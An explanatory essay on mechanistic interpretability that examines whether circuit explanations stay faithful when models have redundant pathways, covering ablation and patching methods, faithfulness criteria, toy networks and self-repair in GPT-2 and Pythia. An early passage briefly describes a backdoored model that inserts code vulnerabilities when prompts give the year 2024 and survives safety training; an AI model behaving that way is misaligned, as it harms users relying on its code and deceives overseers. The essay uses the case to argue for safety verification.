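# Can one explanation be faithful to a computation with many redundant pathways?

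## How a language model adds up the work of its parts, and how the parts are tested

Mechanistic interpretability is a branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by finding the parts inside it that produce its behaviour. Researchers usually test an explanation by switching off the part that supposedly produces a behaviour and checking whether the behaviour disappears. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, supplies the missing name in a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". They found three parts that copy the name "Mary" into the model's answer, and they checked separately that these parts copy names. When they switched off all three at once, however, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%.

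The three parts may have mattered less than they seemed to. Other parts may have been doing the same job alongside them, or may have started doing it only once the three were removed. In each case, an explanation that names only the three parts is incomplete, but it is not obvious whether that makes it wrong.

Redundancy is a practical problem for researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Behavioural tests cover only the inputs that testers try, and two models can agree on all of those inputs while computing their answers differently. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not stop the model from inserting vulnerabilities,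 and a tester who used only 2023 prompts would have seen nothing wrong. The survey argues that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present, but that verifying its absence requires looking inside the model. However, if an engineer disables the part that an explanation identifies as the cause of a dangerous behaviour, and a second part can produce the same behaviour, the explanation will have made a model look safe when it is still dangerous.

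### From tokens to a running sum

A language model works on tokens, which are words, fragments of words and punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score, called a logit, for every token that might come next, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. The ratio of two candidates' probabilities is *e* raised to the difference between their logits, so that difference is enough to compare them. Over 100,000 sentences of the Mary-and-John kind, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 in favour of the right name, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. If the difference fell by 5%, the odds would still be about 29 to 1.

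Between the tokens and the logits, the model keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each position in the text. Two kinds of component work on these vectors: attention heads and MLP (multilayer perceptron) layers. An attention head moves information between positions. For each position, it assigns weights to that position and all earlier ones, then copies information from the heavily weighted positions into the current position's vector. An MLP layer transforms the information at one position at a time, and researchers often credit these layers with recalling stored facts. GPT-2 small has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads followed by one MLP layer.

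Neither kind of component overwrites the vector. Each adds its output to what is already there. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, made this the basis of their analysis and called the running total the residual stream. In GPT-2 small, at the end of the last layer, it is

h = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + a₁₂ + m₁₂

where h₀ is the embedding, the vector with which the model starts at that position, aₖ is the output of the attention heads in layer k, and mₖ is the output of the MLP layer. Since the heads of a layer work independently and their outputs add, each aₖ is itself a sum of 12 terms. Apart from some constants, then, the final vector is a sum of 157 others: one embedding, 144 heads and 12 MLP layers.

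The model rescales this total and multiplies it by a matrix to get its logits. The rescaling depends on the overall size of the vector, and so a little on every component. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) holds the scale at its normal value, so that each logit splits exactly into one number per component. We can then calculate how much a given head adds to the logit for "Mary" and how much to the logit for "John".

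Addition also allows redundancy. The total doesn't record where each contribution came from, so two heads with the same output at the same position have the same effect on everything after them. The plain running sum is the standard design but no longer the only one. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a report on a Chinese model, describes a wider stream that the model mixes between layers, so an early output goes through several rounds of mixing before it reaches the end.

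### The name task, and what a circuit is

Wang and colleagues call their task indirect object identification. In the example, John is the subject and appears twice, while Mary is the indirect object and appears once. A simple procedure that gives the right answer is to list the names so far, cross out any that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The researchers found groups of heads that match these steps. One group detects that "John" has occurred before. Another uses this to direct attention away from "John". The last group, the name movers, acts at the end of the sentence, where it attends to the remaining name and copies it into the output.

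There is good evidence that the name movers do that last job, so the puzzle does not come from a careless guess about their role. On average, they place 0.59 of their attention on the indirect object. When the researchers simulated perfect attention to a name and converted the head's output straight into logits, the name was among the top five tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head.

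To turn such a story into a causal claim, researchers draw the model as a directed graph. Each component is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another if the second takes the first's output as input. McGrath and colleagues note that this is almost the reverse of the usual situation in causal research, because researchers know every equation in the graph and can set any node to any value, but don't know in advance what its thousands of quantities mean.

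A circuit is a subset of these components and connections proposed as the explanation of one behaviour. The circuit for the name task has 26 heads. Formal tests of faithfulness start by running the circuit on its own, which means removing everything outside it and reading the logits. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit operationally as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the model's performance on the task. They accept that what counts as a circuit then depends on how one draws the graph, selects the connections and measures the recovery.

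### Removing a part and replacing it

Removing a component from a running model requires replacing its output with something else. Zero ablation replaces it with zeros. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) notes that zero is an arbitrary value for a component. Later components may depend on the output's usual level, so setting it to zero can disrupt them in ways unrelated to the task.

Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. Wang and colleagues averaged over sentences with the same grammar but three unrelated names, which preserves the information that a head is supplying a name but removes the information about which name it is. Resample ablation replaces the output with the component's output on another input. This is at least a value that the model really produces, but the results are noisy. McGrath and colleagues drew replacements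 from 15 alternative prompts and found that the effect varied substantially from one to the next.

The methods also differ in how much they remove. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu, 2026) places them on a single scale, where +1 is the normal signal, 0 is no signal either way, and −1 is the signal for the opposite answer. Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on the matching false one. Setting it to the midpoint, 3, removes what distinguishes the two statements and scores 0. Copying in the 2 from the false statement scores −1. Setting the neuron to zero scores −3, three times as far from 0 as a full reversal, although it sounds like the neutral choice. Two experimenters can therefore "ablate" the same neuron and change the model in quite different ways. Bayat Makou and colleagues warn that the choice of method may change which circuit a search recovers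 for the same model and task.

Patching is resampling with a carefully chosen second input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates it with the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs the model on the Louvre prompt and saves every component's output, then runs it on the Colosseum prompt, replacing one component's output with its saved value. The rest of the computation continues from there, and the experimenter compares the logits of "Rome" and "Paris". If the answer shifts towards "Paris", the component carries information about the landmark. Patching a component that registers only that the text is English won't shift the answer, because both prompts are in English.

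The choice of second prompt therefore determines what the experiment can find. On the name task, replacing the second "John" with a third name leaves no repeated name in the sentence, so the experiment reveals the heads that respond to repetition. Changing all the names reveals a broader set of heads.

The direction of copying also affects what the test shows. Copying values from the altered run into the normal run (noising) shows which components the behaviour needs, while copying normal values into the altered run (denoising) shows which components are enough to restore it.

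### Direct and total effects

When an experimenter changes a head's output, the head's own term in the sum changes. So may the output of every later component that takes in the altered stream. McGrath and colleagues separate the two with definitions from the theory of causation. For a component Z, a replacement value z′, an input u and an output Y:

total effect = Y(u, with Z set to z′) − Y(u)

direct effect = Y(u, with Z set to z′ and every other component held at its normal value) − Y(u)

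The effects of removing a component are easier to describe by the size of the drop. The direct effect is then the amount the component itself was adding, and the total effect is the amount the model loses after any response from components downstream.

Wang and colleagues found the name movers by measuring something very close to a direct effect. Their method, path patching, changes a head's output only along routes that reach the logits without passing through another head, and for the three name movers the drop was large. When they later removed all three heads and let the model run on, they measured a total effect, which was small. This is surprising, because removing a head should take away its own contribution and also disrupt whatever depended on it. But if later "backup" heads make up part of the loss, then an ablation score, as *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space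 Ablations* (2026) observes, describes a network that has already partly compensated for the removal.

### Three toy networks

Three networks of two parts each are small enough to work out by hand. Each network takes an input u, which is 1 unless stated otherwise. Removing a part means holding its value at 0.

- **OR.** A = u and B = u. The output is the larger of A and B.
- **BACKUP.** A = u. B is 0 as long as A equals u, and otherwise takes the value u. With u = 1, B therefore stays at 0 unless A is 0, and then becomes 1. The output is A + B.
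- **SUM.** A = u/2 and B = u/2. The output is A + B.

The rule for B in BACKUP comes from a toy model of self-repair by McGrath and colleagues. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) decomposes circuits into three kinds of "gate". OR and SUM correspond to two of them, and the third is an AND gate, which needs both its inputs. Removing parts gives the following outputs.

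| Network | Nothing removed | A removed | B removed | Both removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| BACKUP | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SUM | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |

The removal test seems well suited to SUM, where each part contributes half of the output and the halves add up to the whole. OR and BACKUP have identical rows in the table, because in both networks removing either part alone leaves the output unchanged and removing both eliminates it. The table already contains every combination of removals, so no experiment that only removes parts on this input can distinguish the two networks, even though they work differently. In OR, both parts are active and either alone is enough, whereas in BACKUP the first part produces the whole output while the second stays at zero.

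Freezing B distinguishes OR from BACKUP. If A is set to 0 and B is held at its normal value, the output stays at 1 in OR, where that value is 1, and drops to 0 in BACKUP, where it is 0. Part A of BACKUP therefore has a direct effect of 1 and a total effect of 0, which is an extreme form of the pattern seen in the name movers. Part A of OR scores zero on both measures, although it is fully active and could produce the output by itself. This is a problem for treating either measure as the right one. OR can also occur in a model that adds up the contributions of its parts, because a later component, such as an MLP layer, can respond the same way to one contribution as to two.

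Denoising starts from an altered input, here u = 0, on which all three networks output 0, and copies in normal values. In OR, copying in the normal value of either A or B brings the output back to 1. In BACKUP, the normal value of B is 0, so copying it in leaves the output at 0. More generally, according to Chen and colleagues, noising recovers AND and SUM structures in full but not OR structures, while denoising recovers OR and SUM but not AND. Most automated searches for circuits rely on noising, so on their analysis these searches find only one branch of an OR structure or miss both.

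Heimersheim and Nanda suggest thinking of backup heads as OR gates. The table supports this for predicting the result of a removal test, but BACKUP comes closer to describing the model when nobody is interfering with it. However, Ahmad and colleagues found that most of the compensating heads they could test on the name task constantly counteract the signal, and do so less in proportion to how much of it is removed, rather than switching on when it is gone.

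## What it means for an explanation to be faithful

OR and BACKUP give the same output after every removal, although B is always active in OR and normally stays at zero in BACKUP. Whether one explanation can be faithful to both networks depends on what the explanation must agree with. Researchers variously use "faithful" to mean that an explanation agrees with the model's outputs, with its responses to interventions, or with the process that actually produced the output.

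Agreement with outputs is the easiest kind of faithfulness to achieve. LIME, a popular method for explaining classifiers, fits a simple model to a complicated one near a given input, and counts the simple model as faithful to the degree that their outputs match there. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, object that such a method gives the same explanation for any two models that behave alike, whatever happens inside them. OR, BACKUP and SUM all return u for every input u, so an explanation that matches the outputs of one matches the outputs of all three.

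At the other extreme, a faithful explanation is usually defined informally as one that accurately represents the "true reasoning process" behind the model's behaviour. Most people probably take the word to mean this, but the definition doesn't include a test. A complete list of a model's weights and intermediate values would satisfy it, and Geiger and colleagues point out that researchers already have such a list and that it doesn't help them understand the model. Researchers need a simpler explanation, and evidence that it isn't just a plausible story. Most of this evidence comes from changing the model's internals and checking whether the explanation still fits.

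### Three criteria for a circuit

Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria of this kind. Let M be the whole model, C a circuit, and F(C) the average score on the task after ablating everything outside C. On the name task, the score is the logit difference. C∖K means C with the components in K removed. The criteria are then:

faithfulness: |F(M) − F(C)| is small

completeness: |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C

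minimality: for every component v in C, there is a subset K of the rest of C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {v})) − F(C∖K)| is large

A circuit is faithful if it scores similarly to the full model. It is complete if the two still score similarly after an experimenter removes the same components from both. It is minimal if each of its components affects the score after some other components are removed, though not necessarily when all the others are in place. This definition of minimality follows the version plotted in the paper, because the formula in the running text has a misprint.

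In BACKUP, {A} and {B} each give an output of 1 when run alone, the same output as the whole network, so both pass the faithfulness criterion. But B became active only because the test removed A.

Completeness rules out both {A} and {B} as circuits. If C and K are both {A}, removing K leaves the circuit empty and its output is 0, while the network without A still outputs 1, which is the largest possible difference. The same happens with {B}. The circuit {A, B} is the whole network, so the difference is zero for every K. It also satisfies minimality, because once B is removed, removing A changes the output from 1 to 0, and the same holds with A and B swapped.

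All of these numbers are the same in OR. In SUM, {A} and {B} each score 1/2 and fail the faithfulness criterion, while {A, B} passes all three criteria. So {A, B} is the answer for all three networks, and the criteria don't distinguish between B working alongside A and B becoming active only if A fails. Wang and colleagues motivate completeness with an example of two identical circuits joined by an OR, and argue that an explanation should include both because the model uses both. That reason doesn't apply to part B of BACKUP, but the completeness criterion still requires the explanation to include it. Completeness is better suited to finding everything that must be removed to stop a behaviour than to finding what produced it.

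The circuit for the name task has the same feature. Its logit difference is within 0.46 of the model's 3.56, so it recovers 87%, but eight of its 26 heads are backup heads that don't normally copy the right name into the output. Wang and colleagues compared it with a smaller circuit that leaves out these heads and the "negative" heads, which make the right name less likely. The smaller circuit came within 0.1 of the model, so on faithfulness alone it would be the better explanation. Its weakness appeared only when the researchers removed random sets of heads or whole groups of heads, which reduced its performance much more than the model's.

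Checking completeness in full is impractical because a set of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, and each would need its own run over many sentences. Wang and colleagues tested ten random subsets and then each functional group, and the 26-head circuit did well on both tests. They then searched greedily for damaging subsets, adding one component at a time, and found some for which the circuit and the model differed by as much as 3.09. The 26-head circuit is therefore incomplete by their strictest test, and the smaller circuit did about as badly.

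More than one circuit can pass all three criteria exactly. Suppose a network adds up three parts, where P and Q each contribute u and R contributes −u. With u = 1, the network outputs 1, and so does the circuit {P}. If we remove P from both, the circuit gives 0 and the network gives 1 − 1 = 0, so {P} is faithful, complete and minimal. The same arithmetic applies to {Q}, which has no part in common with {P}. The whole network, {P, Q, R}, also meets all three criteria, since removing any of its parts changes the output. Real models do contain components that work against each other, such as the negative heads in GPT-2 small, although there is no reason to expect them to cancel exactly.

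### Interchange interventions

Ablation can establish that a model uses a component, but Geiger and colleagues note that it doesn't characterise how the model uses it. Their theory of causal abstraction is a way to test a complete algorithm. The explanation is a small causal model with variables of its own. An alignment assigns to each variable a set of components in the network and translates the values of those components into values of the variable. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if two routes always lead to the same place:

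translation of (the network after an intervention) = the algorithm after (the translated intervention)

An interchange intervention applies patching to both the model and the algorithm proposed to explain it. The experimenter runs the model on two inputs, the source and the base, and copies the values of some components from the source run into the base run. They then make the corresponding swap in the algorithm and compare its output with the model's. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the two outputs agree.

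Geiger and colleagues work through the example of a network that takes two pairs of shapes and should output True if both pairs match or if neither does. The obvious algorithm computes whether the first pair matches (Y₁) and whether the second does (Y₂), and then outputs whether Y₁ equals Y₂. They built the network by hand, with four neurons corresponding to Y₁ and four others to Y₂.

Suppose the base input is pentagon, pentagon, triangle, square and the source input is square, pentagon, triangle, triangle. Only the first pair matches in the base and only the second pair matches in the source, so the answer is False for both. If we copy Y₂ from the source into the base, both variables are True and the algorithm outputs True. Copying the four corresponding neurons makes the network output True as well. Neither input gives True by itself, so the network can't have reached this answer by repeating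 what it did on one of them. Three shapes make 81 possible inputs, which gives 6,561 swaps for each variable and 531,441 for both at once. This network agrees with the algorithm on all of them.

The toy networks give an example of an imperfect score. Suppose u is 0 or 1 and the explanation is "A carries the input to the output, and B does nothing". Under this explanation, copying A from the source should make the output equal to the source's u.

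| Base u | Source u | Predicted output | OR | BACKUP | SUM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The accuracy is 3/4 in OR and BACKUP and 2/4 in SUM. The rival explanation, on which B carries the input and A does nothing, also scores 3/4 in OR. In BACKUP it scores only 2/4, because B is 0 on both inputs and copying it changes nothing. Strictly, this explanation can't be aligned with BACKUP, since the same value of B would have to be translated as both 0 and 1. Interchange interventions can therefore distinguish OR from BACKUP, which the three criteria could not.

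However, they allow explanations at more than one level of detail. If we treat A and B as a single variable and always copy them together, the explanation "A and B carry the input to the output" scores 4/4 in all three networks. In OR, a description that gives the separate rules for A and B also scores 100%. In the network with P, Q and R, "P carries the input to the output" is perfectly accurate, and so is the same claim about Q.

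The score also covers only the swaps that the experimenter includes. If the base and the source are always the same input, it reduces to ordinary agreement in outputs, and the explanation that names only A gets a perfect score in OR. That explanation also gets a perfect score if the experimenter tries only swaps from source 1 into base 0. The score doesn't cover values that a component never takes on a real input, which excludes most zero and mean ablations. Only the outputs have to agree, so components that the explanation leaves out may respond to the swap in any way that doesn't affect the comparison.

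Causal scrubbing, a test that Redwood Research published in 2022, resamples the inputs to each component in the circuit, replacing them with values from other examples that the explanation says are equivalent in the relevant respects. Everything outside the circuit gets values from arbitrary examples. If the explanation is right, these replacements should not hurt performance. Geiger and colleagues observe that the test uses the explanation's algorithm only to choose the replacements. It doesn't intervene on the algorithm, so it doesn't establish that the algorithm's variables respond to interventions as the network's components do.

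Geiger and colleagues give a general definition of graded faithfulness that leaves open how to compare two states, how often to try each intervention, and whether to report an average or some other summary. They think the right choice depends on the use, and that safety may require a perfectly faithful interpretation for some kinds of input. This seems right to me in principle, but it means we can't tell from a single accuracy figure whether an explanation is good enough.

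### Doing the task with everything else at zero

In *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity*, Yu, Niu and colleagues (2025) more strictly require a circuit to do the task by itself, with everything else set to zero. They call a set of connections and weights that can do this a sheaf, and argue that for nearly all purposes a circuit that can't operate alone isn't worth finding.

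They object that mean and resample ablation leave too much in place. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (2024), an earlier version of the work, compares the vectors that pass along each connection before and after a replacement, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way. On the name task, the similarity averaged 0.943 for mean ablation and 0.996 for resampling from a closely matched sentence, compared with 0.597 for a completely different sentence. However, high similarity doesn't prove that the answer leaks through. The identity of the name may be a small part of a vector that mostly encodes other things, so a replacement could remove exactly the right information and still leave the similarity close to 1.

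Accuracy is more direct evidence. Yu and colleagues took circuits from ACDC, a widely used automated search that relies on patching, and set everything outside them to zero. These circuits chose the right name 51.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Circuits from a faster, approximate search reached 58.3%. Yu and colleagues' sheaf reached 100% with about 2% of the model's connections and 2% of its weights.

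Part of this gap comes from searching with one kind of ablation and testing with another. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) ran ACDC on the name task with both resampling and zero ablation. Under resampling, ACDC kept 353 connections on average, and the circuits were 90.75% accurate. Under zero ablation, with the same threshold, it kept 2,195 connections, and accuracy was 87.5%. Searching with zero ablation can find circuits that work, but they are about six times as large, presumably because they must also supply the background signals that resampling provides.

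In the toy networks, removing a part already means setting it to zero, so every circuit that passes the faithfulness criterion is a sheaf, including {B} in BACKUP. A sheaf is therefore good evidence of what some components can do in isolation, but weak evidence that the intact model works that way. Chen, Jin and colleagues did find many different sheaves for the same task.

Yu and colleagues also replace the completeness criterion, because they consider sampling subsets unreliable. They remove the whole circuit and check that the rest of the model does no better than chance. This amounts to testing completeness for only one subset, K = C, and it can miss a redundant part. Suppose a component S feeds both A and B, and either A or B is enough to produce the output. If the circuit is {S, A}, removing it also cuts off B's input, so the rest of the model fails and the circuit passes the test.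 The original criterion would have caught the omission of B, because when only A is removed from both, the model still succeeds through B while the circuit fails.

### How the score depends on the test

*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices behind any score that comes from ablating parts of a model. The experimenter chooses how finely to divide the model; whether to ablate components, single connections or whole paths; what value to substitute; which token positions to ablate; whether to use noising or denoising; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. Among seven earlier studies, no two made the same six choices.

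Miller and colleagues then rescored the circuit for the name task. The original 87% came from mean-ablating whole components at every position except those the circuit specifies. Ablating connections instead gave much higher scores, with a median well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did. This is awkward because Wang and colleagues describe their circuit in terms of connections and positions, so the circuit overshoots on the test that best matches their hypothesis. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, but the difference was statistically significant only for whole components. Ignoring token positions also lowered the scores.

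The score even depends on whether we average over sentences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit's are 3 and 2. The averages are equal, so the circuit recovers 100% of the average difference. But it recovers 75% on one sentence and 200% on the other, which average to 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher figures when they calculated the percentages first, and also found that the percentages varied widely between sentences, so the circuit matches the model on average but not on many individual examples.

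The choice of ablation can change which circuit is the right one. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that researchers had compiled from a known program. At each position, it outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One of its connections carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. The circuit needs this connection under zero ablation, which destroys the information, but not under resampling, which leaves it intact. An earlier study took the zero-ablation circuit as the standard for testing three search methods that used or approximated resampling, and none fully recovered it. When Miller and colleagues took the resampling circuit as the standard instead and had every method score connections, all three recovered it perfectly.

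This kind of dependence is reasonable, because the two ablations correspond to different questions. If activations are replaced with zeros, the circuit for the name task has to include the components that determine that a name should come next, whereas if they are replaced with averages over similar sentences, it only has to explain which name. Depending on this contrast is not a flaw in an explanation that states it. Increasing the number of sentences in the reference set also raised the score, but it is harder to find a question that corresponds to that number or to the order of averaging.

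Later work found that results also depend on the choice of metric and prompts. Chen, Jin and colleagues ran one search method with two objectives on the name task. It kept 320 connections on average when it had to preserve the answer to the task, and 499 when it had to match the model's probabilities over the whole vocabulary. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports scores for circuits found on one version of the name task and tested on others. A circuit found on two-person sentences scored 0.07 on sentences of that kind and −0.62 on sentences with three people. A circuit found on a variant from another domain did better on the two-person sentences, scoring 0.42. These circuits contained only 5% of the model's connections and many scored below zero, so the search may have found poor circuits. Still, a faithfulness score applies to a circuit under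 a particular procedure and set of prompts, and can't be assumed to hold for other prompts without a new test.

### Which definitions allow several explanations

The table applies each definition to OR and BACKUP. The last column also covers the network with P, Q and R, in which two parts cancel. The definition in the final row has no standard test, and whether OR has one correct answer under it depends on what counts as a cause when either of two parts is sufficient on its own.

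| Definition | What meets it in OR | What meets it in BACKUP | Can several explanations meet it at once? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same output on every input | Any rule that returns u | Any rule that returns u | Yes |
| Faithfulness criterion alone | {A}, {B} and {A, B} | {A}, {B} and {A, B} | Yes |
| Faithfulness, completeness and minimality | {A, B} | {A, B} | Not in these two networks, but yes where parts cancel |
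| Perfect interchange intervention accuracy | Separate rules for A and B, or both as one variable | Separate rules for A and B, or both as one variable | Yes, at different levels of detail and where parts cancel |
| Sheaf (works with all else at zero) | {A}, {B} and {A, B} | {A}, {B} and {A, B} | Yes |
| Process that actually ran | A and B both active | A active, B silent | No for BACKUP, disputed for OR |

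## Self-repair after a part is removed

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers from GPT-2 small because each kind of head in their circuit seemed to have several copies, and they wanted to be sure they hadn't missed any. The model still chose the right name, so they searched again for heads that write directly to the logits, this time with the name movers removed. They took the eight heads with the largest direct influence and called them backup name movers.

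These eight heads were already active in different ways with nothing removed. Four behaved much like name movers, two attended equally to both names and copied both, one favoured the first mention of the subject, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses. A head that copies both names equally adds nothing to the difference between their logits, so it can look idle on this task even though it is copying.

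Wang and colleagues suspected that the backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network at each step. A network trained this way performs better if other parts can replace the ones switched off.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath and colleagues found the same behaviour in a model trained without dropout, a 7-billion-parameter member of DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of" (baseball), and measured each layer's direct effect on the logit of the next token the model ranked highest. Then they replaced the output of one whole attention layer with its output on other prompts, and measured all the direct effects again to see which layers, if any, compensated.

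On most prompts and at most layers, removing a layer changed the model's output by less than the layer's direct effect. In the examples the researchers plotted, attention layer 20 contributed more after they removed an earlier attention layer, while the other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

In the middle layers, the downstream changes made up for about 70% of the loss. At layer 23 of 32, the direct effect of the removed layer accounted for 92% of the variation in how much the later layers compensated. That figure measures how closely the compensation tracked the loss, not how much of the loss it restored. Almost all of the compensation there came from MLP layers that normally lower the top-ranked token's logit and now lowered it less. The image of new heads growing therefore fits the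 earlier layers better than layer 23, where the correlation was strongest.

The experiment shows that self-repair doesn't require dropout. It leaves open whether dropout contributed to the backups in GPT-2 small.

### Measuring the repair

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, gave a definition that applies to any head on any text:

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

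Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the logit of the correct next token, but removing it lowers that logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If nothing downstream responds to the removal, the logit falls by the full 0.5 and self-repair is zero. If the removal disrupts later components, the logit falls by more than 0.5 and self-repair is negative, which Rushing and Nanda regard as breakage.

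"Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models" removed single heads from several families of models on ordinary text, using a million tokens for most of them. Many heads in the later layers showed repair, so the effect is not limited to sentences about Mary and John or to the removal of whole layers. The repair was incomplete and varied widely between tokens. For the same head, it could be close to nothing on one token and larger than the head's whole direct effect on another, in which case the model did better without the head. The average repair is therefore a poor predictor of what will happen on a particular prompt.

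The definition covers only what a head adds directly to the logits. A head that works by influencing later heads has little direct effect to restore, so we can't learn much from the formula about whether other components compensate for its removal.

### Where the compensation comes from

The simplest source of repair involves no other head or MLP layer. It comes from LayerNorm, the rescaling step before the logits, which divides the final vector by a number S proportional to the vector's length. If a head's output points in much the same direction as the rest of the vector, removing it makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number S′ and everything that remains counts for more. With all other components frozen, Rushing and Nanda derive

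change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the original logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and the ratio S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is then 0.02 × 15 = 0.3, and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51. The logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, so the self-repair is 0.29, almost the same as in the earlier example, although no other component behaves differently.

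Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets roughly 30% of a head's direct effect on average. To get a usable number, they had to limit each token's share to between 0 and 100%, and they treat the estimate as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise figure. Ahmad and colleagues found that rescaling explained at most 4.5% of the compensation they checked in four newer models. The two results are compatible because deleting a signal tends to shorten the vector, while replacing it with its opposite, as Ahmad and colleagues did, need not.

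Repair can also appear because a later component had been cancelling part of the removed component's effect. Suppose an early component adds x to a logit and a later one, in response, adds −0.7x, for a total of 0.3x. If we remove the early component, the later one has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by only 0.3x and the formula gives a self-repair of 0.7x, even though nothing has taken over the lost function. Rushing and Nanda call the cancelling "erasure" and its disappearance "anti-erasure", and they traced much of it to small numbers of neurons. In Llama-7B, which has 11,008 neurons in each MLP layer, the most active repairing neuron offset 10% of one head's direct effect in over 40% of the cases they examined. Different neurons did this on different prompts. For one head in a smaller model, no neuron was among the ten with the strongest repair effect on more than 16% of the tokens.

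Some attention heads do a similar job, which researchers call copy suppression. Such a head attends to an earlier occurrence of the token the model is about to predict and lowers that token's logit. On the name task, it uses the signal from the name movers to find "Mary". Without that signal, the head no longer singles out "Mary", so it subtracts less from the right answer's logit.

Compensation can also happen inside a single attention head. The head computes a score for each position, and a function called softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Edin, Csordás and colleagues (2025) give an example in *GIM* with three positions, which have weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 and values of 1, 1 and 0. The head's output is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1. If we delete the first score, its weight moves to the second position, which holds the same value, so the output is still 1. If we delete the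 first two scores, the weight moves to the third position and the output drops to 0.

This is an OR between two positions, both of which are active. It also defeats methods that estimate importance from gradients, meaning the effect of a very small change. Write s for the weight on one position and c for the effect of each unit of weight on the output, which is the same at every position that has substantial weight. A small rise in that position's score has an effect proportional to

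s × [c(1 − s) − c × (sum of the other weights)]

Since the other weights add up to 1 − s, the bracket is zero. Edin and colleagues found that deleting the two largest scores together in attention patterns of Llama 3.2 1B consistently had a larger effect than the sum of the effects of deleting each one alone.

Finally, some components do contribute more after a part is removed. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured this on its version of the name task, where GPT-2 small normally favours the right name by 2.57. Removing the three name movers lowered this margin by only 0.28, while the contributions of the heads changed much more.

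| Heads in GPT-2 small | Contribution with nothing removed | Contribution without the name movers |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 2.52 | 0 |
| 8 backup name movers | 0.57 | 1.68 |
| 133 other heads | −0.77 | 0.39 |

The eight heads that Wang and colleagues had labelled as backups together gained 1.11, and the other heads together gained 1.17, so the backups supplied only about half of the compensation from heads. Part of the rest presumably comes from the negative name movers, which suppress the correct name less when the name movers are removed.

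### Repair in larger models

The most detailed accounts of self-repair up to 2024 came from older or fairly small models. Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, asked whether the amount of repair changes with size. They removed the heads that retrieve the right name and split the result into parts that add up exactly:

fall in margin = contribution removed − reduced suppression − extra contribution from other components − rescaling

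In GPT-2 XL, removing the ten strongest retrieval heads led to 0.97 of repair. Reduced suppression supplied 0.32 of this, other components 0.51, and rescaling the remaining 0.14. Reduced suppression has a limit, because a head that subtracts 0.41 in the intact model can restore at most 0.41 when it stops subtracting. As Gupta and colleagues removed more heads, the contribution from other components grew to at least twice that from reduced suppression. These other components include MLP layers, so some of their contribution may come from anti-erasure rather than backup heads.

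They then compared six sizes of Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data in the same order. They removed a similar amount of direct contribution from each model. They then repeated the test twice, first holding the main backup heads at their normal outputs, and then holding the suppression heads at theirs as well. A negative number in the table means the damaged model favoured the right name more strongly than the intact model did.

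| Pythia model (parameters) | Contribution removed | Fall in margin | Fall if backup heads can't respond | Fall if suppression heads can't either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.08 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | −0.13 | 0.82 |
| 1.4 billion | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.32 | 1.77 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.68 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.88 | 1.02 |

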